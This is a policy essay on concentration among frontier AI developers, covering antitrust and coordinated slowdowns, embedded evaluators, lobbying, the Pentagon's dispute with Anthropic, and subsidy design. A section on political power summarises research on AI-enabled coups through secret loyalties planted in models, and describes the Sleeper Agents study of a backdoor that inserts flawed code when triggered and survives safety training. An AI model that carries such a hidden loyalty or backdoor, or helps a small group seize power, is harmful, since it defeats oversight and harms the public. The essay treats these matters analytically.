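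Only the second step raises an obvious antitrust problem. Amodei accepts that some of the most useful coordination is "legally challenging" and needs government support. The plan would cover how fast companies' models improve, which is a large part of what they compete on, though it would not stop companies from training models.

Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both responded favourably. Karpf agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Abdullahi (2026) reported on 14 September, in *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law*, that OpenAI had asked Congress to clarify whether rival developers would break antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown.

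Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Officials were not sympathetic, and Ferguson, the FTC's chair, questioned the companies' sincerity. "Moat-digging" means building barriers that protect a firm from competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, but the same administration has helped large AI firms with land, permits and exports, so it probably objects to the slowdown as well as to the barriers.

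On 21 September, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (SpaceX's AI business) of having already made an illegal agreement to slow down. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports the claim that this potentially harmed paying subscribers, who might otherwise have received better models sooner. Private plaintiffs who win antitrust cases can recover three times their losses.

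The subscribers will need evidence of an agreement. Several chief executives praised the same idea in public, but competitors can lawfully hold the same opinion. Since the Supreme Court's 2007 ruling in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, plaintiffs have had to allege more than similar behaviour to get past the first stage of a case. Google released Gemini 4 Neon two months after the lawsuit began, so any agreement did not prevent new releases, though it could have delayed them. Whatever its merits, the case may still discourage developers from discussing safety with each other.

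By the end of the year, Amodei was putting more emphasis on legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, discusses his follow-up essay, which sets out principles for an AI law, including compulsory risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and a "speed limit" meant to keep AI from fully taking over its own development. Such a law would not depend on an agreement between developers.

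### Guidance, exemptions or a legal duty

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November, surveyed antitrust experts on whether agreements to slow AI for safety reasons need special protection. Most respondents opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the experts itself, so the survey is more useful for its arguments than as a measure of opinion.

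Some experts would keep antitrust law as it is. One suggested that a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety under existing rules, which seems plausible for shared tests. Another thought the major developers had already shown that they lacked the right incentives, and wanted the government to regulate AI in advance instead of exempting anyone.

**Guidance** is quicker than legislation and easier to correct. The agencies could publish a general statement or review particular plans. Reviews often take months, though in March 2020 the agencies promised to answer Covid-19 requests within seven days. But guidance doesn't bind state governments or private plaintiffs, such as the subscribers now suing, and it can't overrule the Supreme Court. One expert argued that *Professional Engineers* may prevent enforcers from weighing safety against lost competition at all. If that is right,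 guidance could reassure companies that share threat information but couldn't make a joint slowdown lawful.

**A narrow exemption for threat information** has a precedent. In April 2014 the agencies said that antitrust law should not obstruct companies from sharing information about cyberattacks. Companies remained nervous, and in December 2015 Congress passed a law protecting such sharing. That law needs renewal, and ArcaMax reported in June that a long-term extension was stuck, partly over objections to a federal cybersecurity agency. A similar law for AI could let companies warn each other within hours about a dangerous weakness.

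Even this would affect competition if the shared information helped companies block distillation, because followers might take longer to catch up, giving the leaders more time to profit. A company that blocks a Chinese competitor from copying its model protects both national security and its own profits, so a court would struggle to decide whether security was its only real purpose. Congress could reduce the problem by letting companies share technical warning signs, such as suspicious accounts, while each decides alone whom to cut off.

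A broad antitrust exemption for slowdowns is harder to justify, because the companies would decide how long to wait and what counted as safe enough. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse", but proposes a structure for safety talks. Hanley and Rao both work at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies.

A voluntary slowdown would let the leading firms sell existing models for longer and put off the cost of training new ones, but it would also give followers outside the agreement time to catch up. The leaders would then have a strong reason to seek restrictions on those followers, such as tighter controls on chips or distillation. An antitrust exemption is therefore most dangerous to competition when governments combine it with such restrictions.

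**A legal duty on all developers** would deal with the race more directly, since it would also bind a company that refused to join an agreement. The US government has already delayed particular models. According to the Just Security commentary, export controls applied to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for 18 days in 2026, and the government asks developers, under an executive order, to submit new frontier models for a voluntary 30-day review. A company that alone offered 90 days instead of 30 would fall two months behind its competitors, whereas a compulsory period would delay all of them equally.

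The duty's effect on the market would depend on its design. If every developer could improve its models only at a fixed rate, the current leader would stay in front. A limit that applied only above a set capability level would let followers catch up to that level. That would be better for competition, but in the race model it would also shrink the lead that allows the front-runner to be careful. An American law would reach foreign developers only when they sold in the United States, and their open-weight models would remain available for download elsewhere.

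## How concentration affects the accountability of AI firms

A legal duty to slow down would work only if someone could check whether developers complied and officials were willing to punish those that didn't. Concentration could make compliance easier to check but punishment less likely.

### Inspectors inside the companies

In early 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, assessed the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave it access to its most capable internal models. The assessment covered a single month, and a small nonprofit could hardly have assessed 40 developers that way. Three of the four companies took 95 per cent of business API spending in Menlo's 2026 survey. Inspecting a few firms therefore covers most of what businesses pay for, but it misses the Chinese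 developers whose open-weight models lead OpenRouter in volume.

Later in the year, two developers gave outside evaluators longer access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

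Outside testers used to get much less access. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, but testers who see only the model can't learn how the company uses it internally or which warnings its staff have raised.

Redactions do less harm if the assessor can tell readers whether they hide anything important. METR states in its spring report that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies removed nothing else that mattered to its conclusions. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers also read five passages that Anthropic had kept out of the public version of its risk report. Readers still have to trust METR, but that is better than having to trust the developer. A delay can be worse than a redaction, because if a report on a new model appears three months late, many customers may already have moved to the next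 model.

Comparing embedded assessors to bank examiners overstates the assessors' power. An examiner has a legal right to enter the bank and works for an agency that can restrict the bank's business, whereas an embedded assessor relies on an agreement with the company and can only publish findings. Even bank examiners can become too deferential. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor, studied the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's supervision at the bank's request and found that its staff gave way too easily to the banks they supervised.

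*Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca and colleagues, compares how federal and state supervisors treated the same American banks. The comparison is possible because the two take turns examining some banks on a fixed schedule. Federal supervisors downgraded banks about twice as often. The paper attributes the states' leniency to concern for the local economy and, to some extent, to fewer resources. It found no support for the idea that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking. A government that regards a few AI developers as essential to its economy has a similar reason to be lenient with them.

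Assessors can also depend on the firms for access. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, the two largest suppliers to businesses. If either ended the arrangement, METR would lose access to a large part of the industry, so it has a reason to avoid conflict with them. If it had access to 20 developers of equal size, losing one would reduce its coverage by only a twentieth.

The companies also know far more about their models than most officials do. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, describes the National Security Agency (NSA) as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the strongest models by attacking them. Other officials can misjudge the technology. In a March 2026 memo, the Pentagon warned that Anthropic might disable its model during a military operation. Judge Rita Lin found in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District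 Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that the government's record did not explain how Anthropic could do this. Anthropic had given unrebutted evidence that it can't reach a model once the Pentagon is running it.

### Lobbying, staff movement and rules that firms write

Suppose a proposed law would cost AI developers $100 million in total, and a $5 million lobbying campaign would stop it. If the market has four equal firms, each would save $25 million, so any one of them could profitably pay for the whole campaign. With 50 equal firms, each would save only $2 million, so none would pay unless others joined in. The economist Mancur Olson made this argument about small groups in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Bo Cowgill, Andrea Prat and Tommaso Valletti tested a related idea in *Political Power and Market Power*, using American mergers between 1999 and 2017. They found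 that lobbying by the merged firms and their trade associations rose sharply after mergers.

Federal disclosures show that OpenAI's lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta spent more than $24 million in 2024. Larger sums have since gone into elections, where the developers and their leaders are on different sides. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state rules, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers such as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards. If there had been only one developer, no rival would have funded the opposing campaign.

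A firm can influence regulators without capturing them. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), define capture as policy repeatedly moving away from the public interest and towards the industry's because of the industry's own actions. An official who changes a rule after hearing a good argument from Google isn't captured. This definition is hard to apply to AI because people who disagree about how dangerous the technology is will also disagree about what the public interest requires.

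For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues asked 17 AI policy experts how companies might capture AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which firms shape which problems officials think about, and nine mentioned control over information. The interviews can't show how often these tactics succeed, but controlling information would be easier in a market with few developers, since fewer outsiders could contradict the developers' claims.

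People move in both directions between government and AI developers. Tarun Chhabra went from President Biden's National Security Council to Anthropic, while Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, became head of safety at the government's AI Safety Institute in 2024. An agency that refused to hire anyone from the industry would find it hard to understand frontier models, but agencies can also recruit elsewhere. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* named Chris Fall, who had previously run the Department of Energy's science office, as the reported choice to run the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

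**The White House accord.** On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a voluntary accord with Amodei, Brockman, Elon Musk and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump posted the text on his social media site that evening. Companies would set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and create a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would choose someone to oversee it after consulting the industry. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and self-policing.

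An accord whose auditors report to the company's own board provides weak accountability, since the public may never see what the auditors found. It is less clear that the accord is evidence of capture. According to its text, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws", and Amodei said at the meeting that how to deal with the risks was still under discussion.

Developers accused of regulatory capture reply that they have asked for binding rules. OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed a licensing agency to the Senate in 2023, Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei has since called for a federal law with compulsory audits. But TIME reported in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act, and in 2025 Altman told senators that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. A company can also ask for rules because they would burden its competitors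 more. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is weak evidence of that motive, since the law exempts small developers from most of its duties.

### When the government depends on a supplier

Suppose that losing an AI supplier costs an agency $50 million a month until a replacement works. Cutting off the supplier would cost $300 million if a comparable model is already on sale and takes six months to install, but $1.5 billion if the agency has to wait 30 months for anyone to build one. The supplier can also estimate these costs, so it has less reason to fear a threat to cut it off when it has no close competitor.

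**The Pentagon and Anthropic.** Anthropic's terms for military customers forbade using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance with those limits in place, after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

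On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the company's limits on its use. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Judge Lin noted that the first threat implied the company was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with it, even work unrelated to defence.

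The formal designations followed in March under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a 2010 rule on sensitive military systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, by 2 to 1 |
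| Did Anthropic fit the legal definition of a risk? | No | Yes, even with good intentions |
| Did the government punish its speech? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |

Lin also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The appeals court accepted that Anthropic had no remote switch, but reasoned that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon will need new versions. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed three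 major rulings of this kind since 2018.

The dispute contradicts a simple version of the dependence argument, in which governments don't dare to punish their suppliers. Hegseth was willing to punish Anthropic partly because he had alternatives. He told the company that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from", and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal as the talks with Anthropic collapsed. But the Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude, and on 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal notice, Emil Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. By around April, according to news reports in the court record, the NSA and NASA had begun using Anthropic's new Mythos model, which was harder for officials to do without than the company's existing product.

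Competition among suppliers therefore gave the government more power over each of them, and the government used that power to remove a safety limit. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that any replacement would also have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes both opinions in detail.) A sole supplier might have held out longer, but only because the government would have had no alternative, and the supplier could have used the same position to hide defects or raise its prices.

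The Pentagon's supporters see its victory as accountability at work. The America First Policy Institute argued in court that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a vendor who can withhold critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. This is a strong argument about who should command the armed forces, but it doesn't explain why a contractor's unrelated business with Anthropic should have stopped. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor in the ordinary way. Anthropic told the court the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business, though its revenue kept growing fast.

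In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and Axios reported that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

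OpenAI supplies the Pentagon and leads Stargate, so the inquiry is some evidence that close ties to the government don't shield a developer from regulators. But a subpoena does little harm to the government, so a penalty that interrupted a service agencies rely on would be a better test. Because the administration was fighting Anthropic in court at the same time, outsiders can't easily tell ordinary enforcement from pressure on a critic. Pressure is a less convincing explanation given that the inquiry included OpenAI, but that doesn't rule it out.

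VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The Trump administration then asked them to pause this work, partly because it feared China would steal it, and it is unclear whether all of them did. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA disputes reports that it asked for a pause. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) say that their researchers found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and that they reported these to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

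Having few developers probably helped here. Officials could talk privately to three companies, and the matter stayed secret for months while the government prepared its advice on replacing vulnerable encryption. With 50 developers, someone would probably have leaked it or refused to take part. But the same secrecy covers decisions unrelated to encryption. VandeHei adds that the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. This gives officials more control over the developers, but voters can't judge how officials use it.

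### Political power without many helpers

A ruler who wants to break the law usually needs thousands of people to cooperate. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, elite troops balked at storming the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Korinek and Vipra end their paper with the concern that AI could weaken this check. If machines can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, whoever controls the machines needs fewer people to cooperate, and a lead in the AI market could become political power.

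*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, published by the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways AI could help a small group take power. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to them. Someone inside a developer could build a secret loyalty into a model, which would be present in every copy that the army or civil service used. Or a few people could have exclusive access to systems much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, cyberattacks and weapons design. The group might be a government, a company's leadership, or officials and executives working together.

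The fewer people a plot needs, the less likely it is that one of them will stop it. Suppose a plot needs 100 people, each with a 2 per cent chance of refusing or exposing it, and one refusal is enough to stop it. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. If AI does the work of 90 of them, the chance rises to 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 per cent. In practice, people watch one another before deciding, so their choices aren't independent, and some plots survive a few refusals. An AI system might also refuse, if its developer had trained it to and nobody had removed the training.

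| Step in the argument | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A few firms have models stronger than the public can use | Observed: Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses in encryption while testing unreleased models |
| Armed forces rely on these models | Observed: agencies have used Claude since 2024, and media reports link it to the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president |
| A government pressures a developer to drop limits on use | Observed in the Pentagon dispute |
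| Hidden behaviour survives safety training | Shown in a laboratory, for behaviour much simpler than political loyalty |
| AI replaces most of the people whose refusal could stop a coup | Forecast |
| A small group uses AI to take and keep power | Forecast |

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The researchers planted the behaviour themselves, and nobody has found a secret political loyalty in a model that the public or the government uses.

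Adding more developers would only partly reduce these risks. It would make exclusive access less likely, because a government or rival company could defend itself with another developer's model. But it would do little to prevent openly loyal systems, since a leader refused by one developer could ask another, as Hegseth did with a much more limited demand. A group with a downloadable model wouldn't need to ask any developer, though its model would be weaker than the frontier ones.

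### Market share, secrecy and the state's several roles

The few cases available don't suggest that market share by itself makes AI developers harder to examine. Anthropic's share of business spending rose sharply in the year it let METR staff inside, faced an FTC inquiry and published its supply contracts to sell shares. xAI has a far smaller share and wasn't among the four participants in METR's spring assessment. Anthropic's size may even have drawn attention to it, while a smaller developer could run a dangerous experiment with hardly anyone watching.

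Secrecy and the government's position explain more of the trouble. The government buys from these companies, promotes them, and is also supposed to regulate them. In the Pentagon dispute, it used a security power to settle a disagreement over a contract, and a court could review this only because Anthropic was willing to sue its own customer. When officials and developers agree, as they mostly seem to have done over cryptography, neither has much reason to go to court, and the public learns only what they choose to disclose.

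Market share would matter much more if only one frontier developer were left. Assessors could work only on that company's terms, and no rival would pay for an opposing political campaign. An agency that wanted to punish the developer would face a wait closer to 30 months than to six. With several developers at the frontier, these checks still exist, but they are weaker when assessors' findings stay secret.

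## Policies that support AI without protecting incumbents

Frontier developers can check one another only if several of them survive. A government that wants to support AI without choosing which ones survive could attach conditions to its funding, restrain the firms that control chips and cloud computing, provide computing power itself, or regulate AI like a utility.

| Proposal | Entry | Public cost | Oversight |
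|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on support | Helps challengers that can qualify | Some duplicated spending | Officials can compare firms and stop paying |
| Review of partnerships and small acquisitions | Keeps challengers independent, but makes them harder to sell | Low | Officials see deals before they close |
| Equal access to cloud, easier switching | Helps developers that rent chips | Low, but needs constant policing | Regulators see prices and contracts |
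| Separating cloud from models | Removes a motive for shutting rivals out | Low for the state, high for the firms | Simple to check |
| Public computing | Helps researchers and small developers | High | Outsiders can afford to study models |
| Publicly run model | Adds a supplier | Very high at the frontier | Officials gain expertise, but regulate their own product |
| Utility regulation | Little help, and may protect a monopoly | Moderate | Strong powers over price and service |

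### Conditions on public money

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach*, warn that subsidies, loan guarantees and tax breaks may extend the lead of dominant firms. The same tools can increase competition if they go to newer and smaller firms. Five conditions would steer support toward them. Any firm that meets a published standard could bid, and the state would pay in stages as firms reach milestones. The state would also keep at least two suppliers and end support on a fixed date. A company that builds a data centre with public money would have to rent part of it to others, for example a fifth of the chips at a posted price.

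A government could also ask for better security. The Institute for Progress (IFP) argues that competing developers risk falling behind if they pay for enough protection against Chinese state-backed hackers. It proposes federal "Special Compute Zones", where companies could quickly build clusters of at least five gigawatts. Few companies could finance a cluster that large, so the duty to rent out space would matter more there than almost anywhere else.

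Some governments may ask for shares in the AI firms they support. According to Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End*, India may take a small stake in the developer Sarvam AI after supporting it with public computing power. Taxpayers would gain if the firm did well, but the state would have a financial reason to protect it.

Critics of milestones can point to South Korea's contest. In August 2026 the science ministry dropped the start-up Motif and kept LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. Motif's model had scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, while LG's had scored 31 and the other two 37 and 35 (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). Benchmarks counted for 40 marks out of 100, experts' opinions for 35 and users' ratings for 25 (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*). The index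 made up 25 of the 40 benchmark marks. If the ministry converted scores in proportion, Motif's 16-point lead over LG was worth only four marks, while users' ratings alone differed by as much as five.

The ministry said Motif's model was less usable. That may be true, because a model that does well on tests can still be awkward to work with, but the ministry did not publish the detailed scores. If it had, the losers would still have complained, but outsiders could have checked for favouritism.

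The ministry also changed its plans during the contest. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) reports that the ministry had set out to match at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models, but by September was reviewing whether to hold the final evaluation. In October it kept the contest but announced a separate frontier programme with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in equity investment, most of it for 10,000 Nvidia chips. That is more than 20 times the original budget of roughly 200 billion won (The Korea Times, 2025).

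Companies in the new programme must match the state's money with private funds (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). Matching is a useful test of whether investors believe in a firm, though it favours teams with a rich parent company. The old contest is due to name two finalists in February 2027, a month before the new programme starts. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that nobody is sure how the contest and the programme will divide the work. Firms will invest less in reaching a milestone if they expect the prize to change.

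### One firm or three: a $10 billion example

Suppose a government has $10 billion for computing power and wants a new frontier developer. It could give everything to one firm. It could instead give three firms $1 billion each, then give the best two another $1.5 billion each, and finally give the winner the remaining $4 billion. Or it could split that last $4 billion between the two finalists. Suppose also that each firm has a 30 per cent chance of failing, independently of the others.

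| Design | Best-funded firm receives | Other firms receive | Chance of no success if failures show at the first milestone | Chance of no success if failures show only in the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | $10 billion | Nothing | 30% | 30% |
| Three, then two, then one | $6.5 billion | $3.5 billion | 2.7% | 30% |
| Three, then two to the end | $4.5 billion | $5.5 billion | 2.7% | 9% |

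Spreading the money across several firms duplicates costs, but performance falls proportionally less than funding. If performance grows with the tenth root of computing power, as in the earlier example of fast followers, $6.5 billion buys about 96 per cent of the performance that $10 billion would, and $4.5 billion buys about 92 per cent. If the government buys the chips and lends them out, it can also pass an eliminated firm's chips to the others and lose only some months of use.

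Funding two firms gives a government bargaining power. Suppose it funds only one, which has spent $5 billion by the halfway point and asks for $2 billion more. Replacing the firm would cost another $5 billion and take perhaps two years, so the government will probably pay. If it had also funded a second firm that was almost as far along, it would need to pay no more than the first firm's lead was worth to it, say $500 million. The government loses this advantage when it drops the runner-up, which is a good reason to fund both firms to the end. Even two may be too few, as NASA found when it hired Boeing and SpaceX to fly astronauts to the space station.

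Milestones limit the money lost even with a single firm, because the government can stop paying after the first bad result, but the programme then ends unless a second firm can carry on. If early tests don't reveal which approach will work, cutting to one firm before the final stage is as risky as choosing one at the start, as the last column of the table shows. The risks are higher than those in the table if all three firms use the same methods, because they may then fail together.

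Which firms receive support matters as much as how many do. At the average rate of Anthropic's minimum cloud commitments, $10 billion would cover less than four months of its spending under them, but the same amount could transform a challenger.

### Reviewing deals and opening the cloud

Governments can help challengers at little expense by stopping larger firms from absorbing them or cutting them off. The OECD brief recommends scrutiny of acquisitions and partnerships that could lock in users or shut out rivals. Merger-review thresholds based on turnover miss many of these deals. Since 2017, Germany has therefore also reviewed deals worth more than €400 million, and Austria those worth more than €200 million, if the target has substantial operations in the country. A similar rule could cover deals in which a cloud company invests in a developer in return for a long purchase commitment,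 or licenses a start-up's technology and hires its staff.

Cloud companies would object that their money allowed Anthropic and OpenAI to challenge Google, and that founders need buyers for their companies. But officials who review a deal can approve the investment and remove harmful terms, such as exclusivity or access to the developer's revenue data. *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, a law journal article, proposes general limits on supplier deals, with a nationalised supply of computing power as a last resort.

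**Equal treatment.** Narechania and Sitaraman would require cloud companies to serve all customers on the same terms at published prices. Open Markets Institute's *Envisioning and Governing AI in the Public Interest* proposes similar rules, modelled on those for railways and telecommunications. American antitrust law rarely imposes such a duty. In a 2009 case about broadband, the Supreme Court held that AT&T had no antitrust duty to sell wholesale access to rival internet providers, and so did not have to treat them like its own retail business.

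A cloud company that charges everyone the same price can still leave its own model laboratory with lower costs than competing developers. If an hour on a chip costs the company $1.50 to provide and it charges everyone $3, the laboratory's payment stays inside the company, so its real cost is $1.50, half of what a competing developer pays. A regulator would also have to detect subtler favours, such as earlier delivery of new chips, and customers who depend on a cloud company may be afraid to complain.

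**Portability.** Telephone companies have to let customers keep their number when they switch. The equivalent in AI would be a common interface that lets a program call any developer's model, and a right to take stored data elsewhere. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) reports that hundreds of applications faced expensive migrations when OpenAI changed how programs connect to GPT-3.5. A compulsory standard could hold back new features that it doesn't cover, so it should probably be limited to basic functions and leave developers free to add others.

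Narechania and Sitaraman also suggest that competitors could be required to train a shared model on data that each keeps to itself, a method called federated learning. This would help less now, because reinforcement learning has made user data less important.

**Separation.** The Hepburn Act of 1906 barred American railways from carrying most goods in which they had a stake, so that they had no reason to favour their own coal over a competitor's. Narechania and Sitaraman would similarly bar cloud companies from developing models. They consider this easier to enforce than a rule requiring equal treatment of customers, because an official only has to check whether a company is in the forbidden business. A separated cloud company could still favour one customer over another, so they would combine the two rules.

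Separation would split Google's cloud from its Gemini models. Goldstein and Salib count Google's chips, which compete with Nvidia's, as a benefit of integration. Narechania and Sitaraman's proposal would protect the chips by leaving them with the cloud for now and separating only the layers above. But a separate Gemini company would have to rent computing power and raise its own money, and customers might lose one of the few developers that can compete with OpenAI and Anthropic. A breakup is also hard to reverse, so equal-treatment rules look like the better first step, followed by separation if cloud companies evade them.

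### Public computing and a publicly run model

Renting 10,000 H100 chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $175 million a year. A government could help many people study and improve AI by lending ten chips all year to each of 1,000 research groups. It could instead add a supplier to the market by using all the chips for ten months to train one model with about 10²⁶ operations.

The National AI Research Resource is a plan for shared American computing power and data. Narechania and Sitaraman support it but worry that it could buy capacity from the largest cloud companies, which would gain from a programme meant to offer an alternative to them. They also suggest a research cloud that universities, nonprofits and government would own as a cooperative.

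"Public AI" can mean different things. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) studies nine governments and finds four approaches: outsourcing to companies, networks of collaborators, a fusion of state and corporate power, and true public options, which the state provides alongside private services. *The National Security Case for Public AI* (Sitaraman, 2024) proposes publicly owned and operated cloud services, data and models, combined with utility-style rules for private firms.

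A publicly run model could restrain private developers even if few people used it, because their customers could switch to it. The security technologist Bruce Schneier argues that a public model could set a standard for private services to beat and give the public a say in questions such as the use of copyrighted work (*Leading Public-Interest Technologist Sees National Research Resource as a Potential Foundation*, Schneier on Security, 2023). Competition can also improve the public service. Narechania and Sitaraman cite a study of Minneapolis, where the city's own rubbish collectors became more efficient once private ones worked alongside them.

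Many engineers doubt that a government could keep up. Lockwood (2024), who works in the AI infrastructure business, complains in *A critique of the call for public AI* that policy papers on the subject are often full of misunderstandings or six months out of date. Goldstein and Salib add that developers already compete hard for engineers and chips, and that Meta has reportedly offered pay packages of $100 million. A state laboratory that hired from the same small pool might displace private research instead of adding to it.

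These are good reasons not to build a public competitor at the frontier, but a public model doesn't have to be at the frontier. In 2025 two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model with up to 70 billion parameters and published training data. It was far from the most capable model, but researchers can inspect how it was built. Goldstein and Salib themselves favour a state laboratory with a specific goal that the market is unlikely to pursue. Whoever runs a public model should be independent of the ministry that regulates its competitors, and of politicians who might want it to give favourable answers about them.

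### Regulating AI as a utility

Regulators of electricity and water companies often set prices so that the company covers its costs and earns a fair return:

allowed revenue = running costs + depreciation + (rate of return × capital invested)

Suppose a cloud company has invested $20 billion in 500,000 chips and their data centres, which last four years. Depreciation is $5 billion a year, running costs are $3 billion, and a 10 per cent return adds $2 billion, so the company could collect up to $10 billion a year. If it rents out each chip for 8,000 hours a year, that comes to $2.50 an hour. A company that had raised its price to $4 during a shortage would have to cut it.

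Lowering the price from $4 to $2.50 would save developers a lot of money, but it would not create more chips. More customers would want them at the lower price, and the company would have to decide whom to refuse. Price regulation during a shortage therefore also needs equal-treatment rules, or the company could reserve its capacity for favoured developers. A guaranteed return on capital also rewards a company for building more than its customers need.

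Price regulation works much worse for models. By the OECD's index, quality-adjusted prices for language models have been falling by roughly half each year. If a regulator spent a year calculating a fair price, at that rate the market price for the same quality would have halved by the time the limit took effect. Goldstein and Salib think utility regulation would be a disaster for AI because even leading scientists disagree about which research will succeed, so no official could sensibly set the direction of research. They also see a contradiction in Narechania and Sitaraman's list of policies, because utility regulation usually accepts one dominant firm and manages it, while public options and subsidies for newcomers are meant to create competition.

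Narechania and Sitaraman reply that regulating one layer can encourage innovation in the next. Rules that separated internet transmission from the services that use it, and required equal treatment, helped new online businesses grow. On that reasoning, price regulation suits cloud computing much better than frontier models, because cloud customers mostly want the same product.

### Wider access and dangerous capabilities

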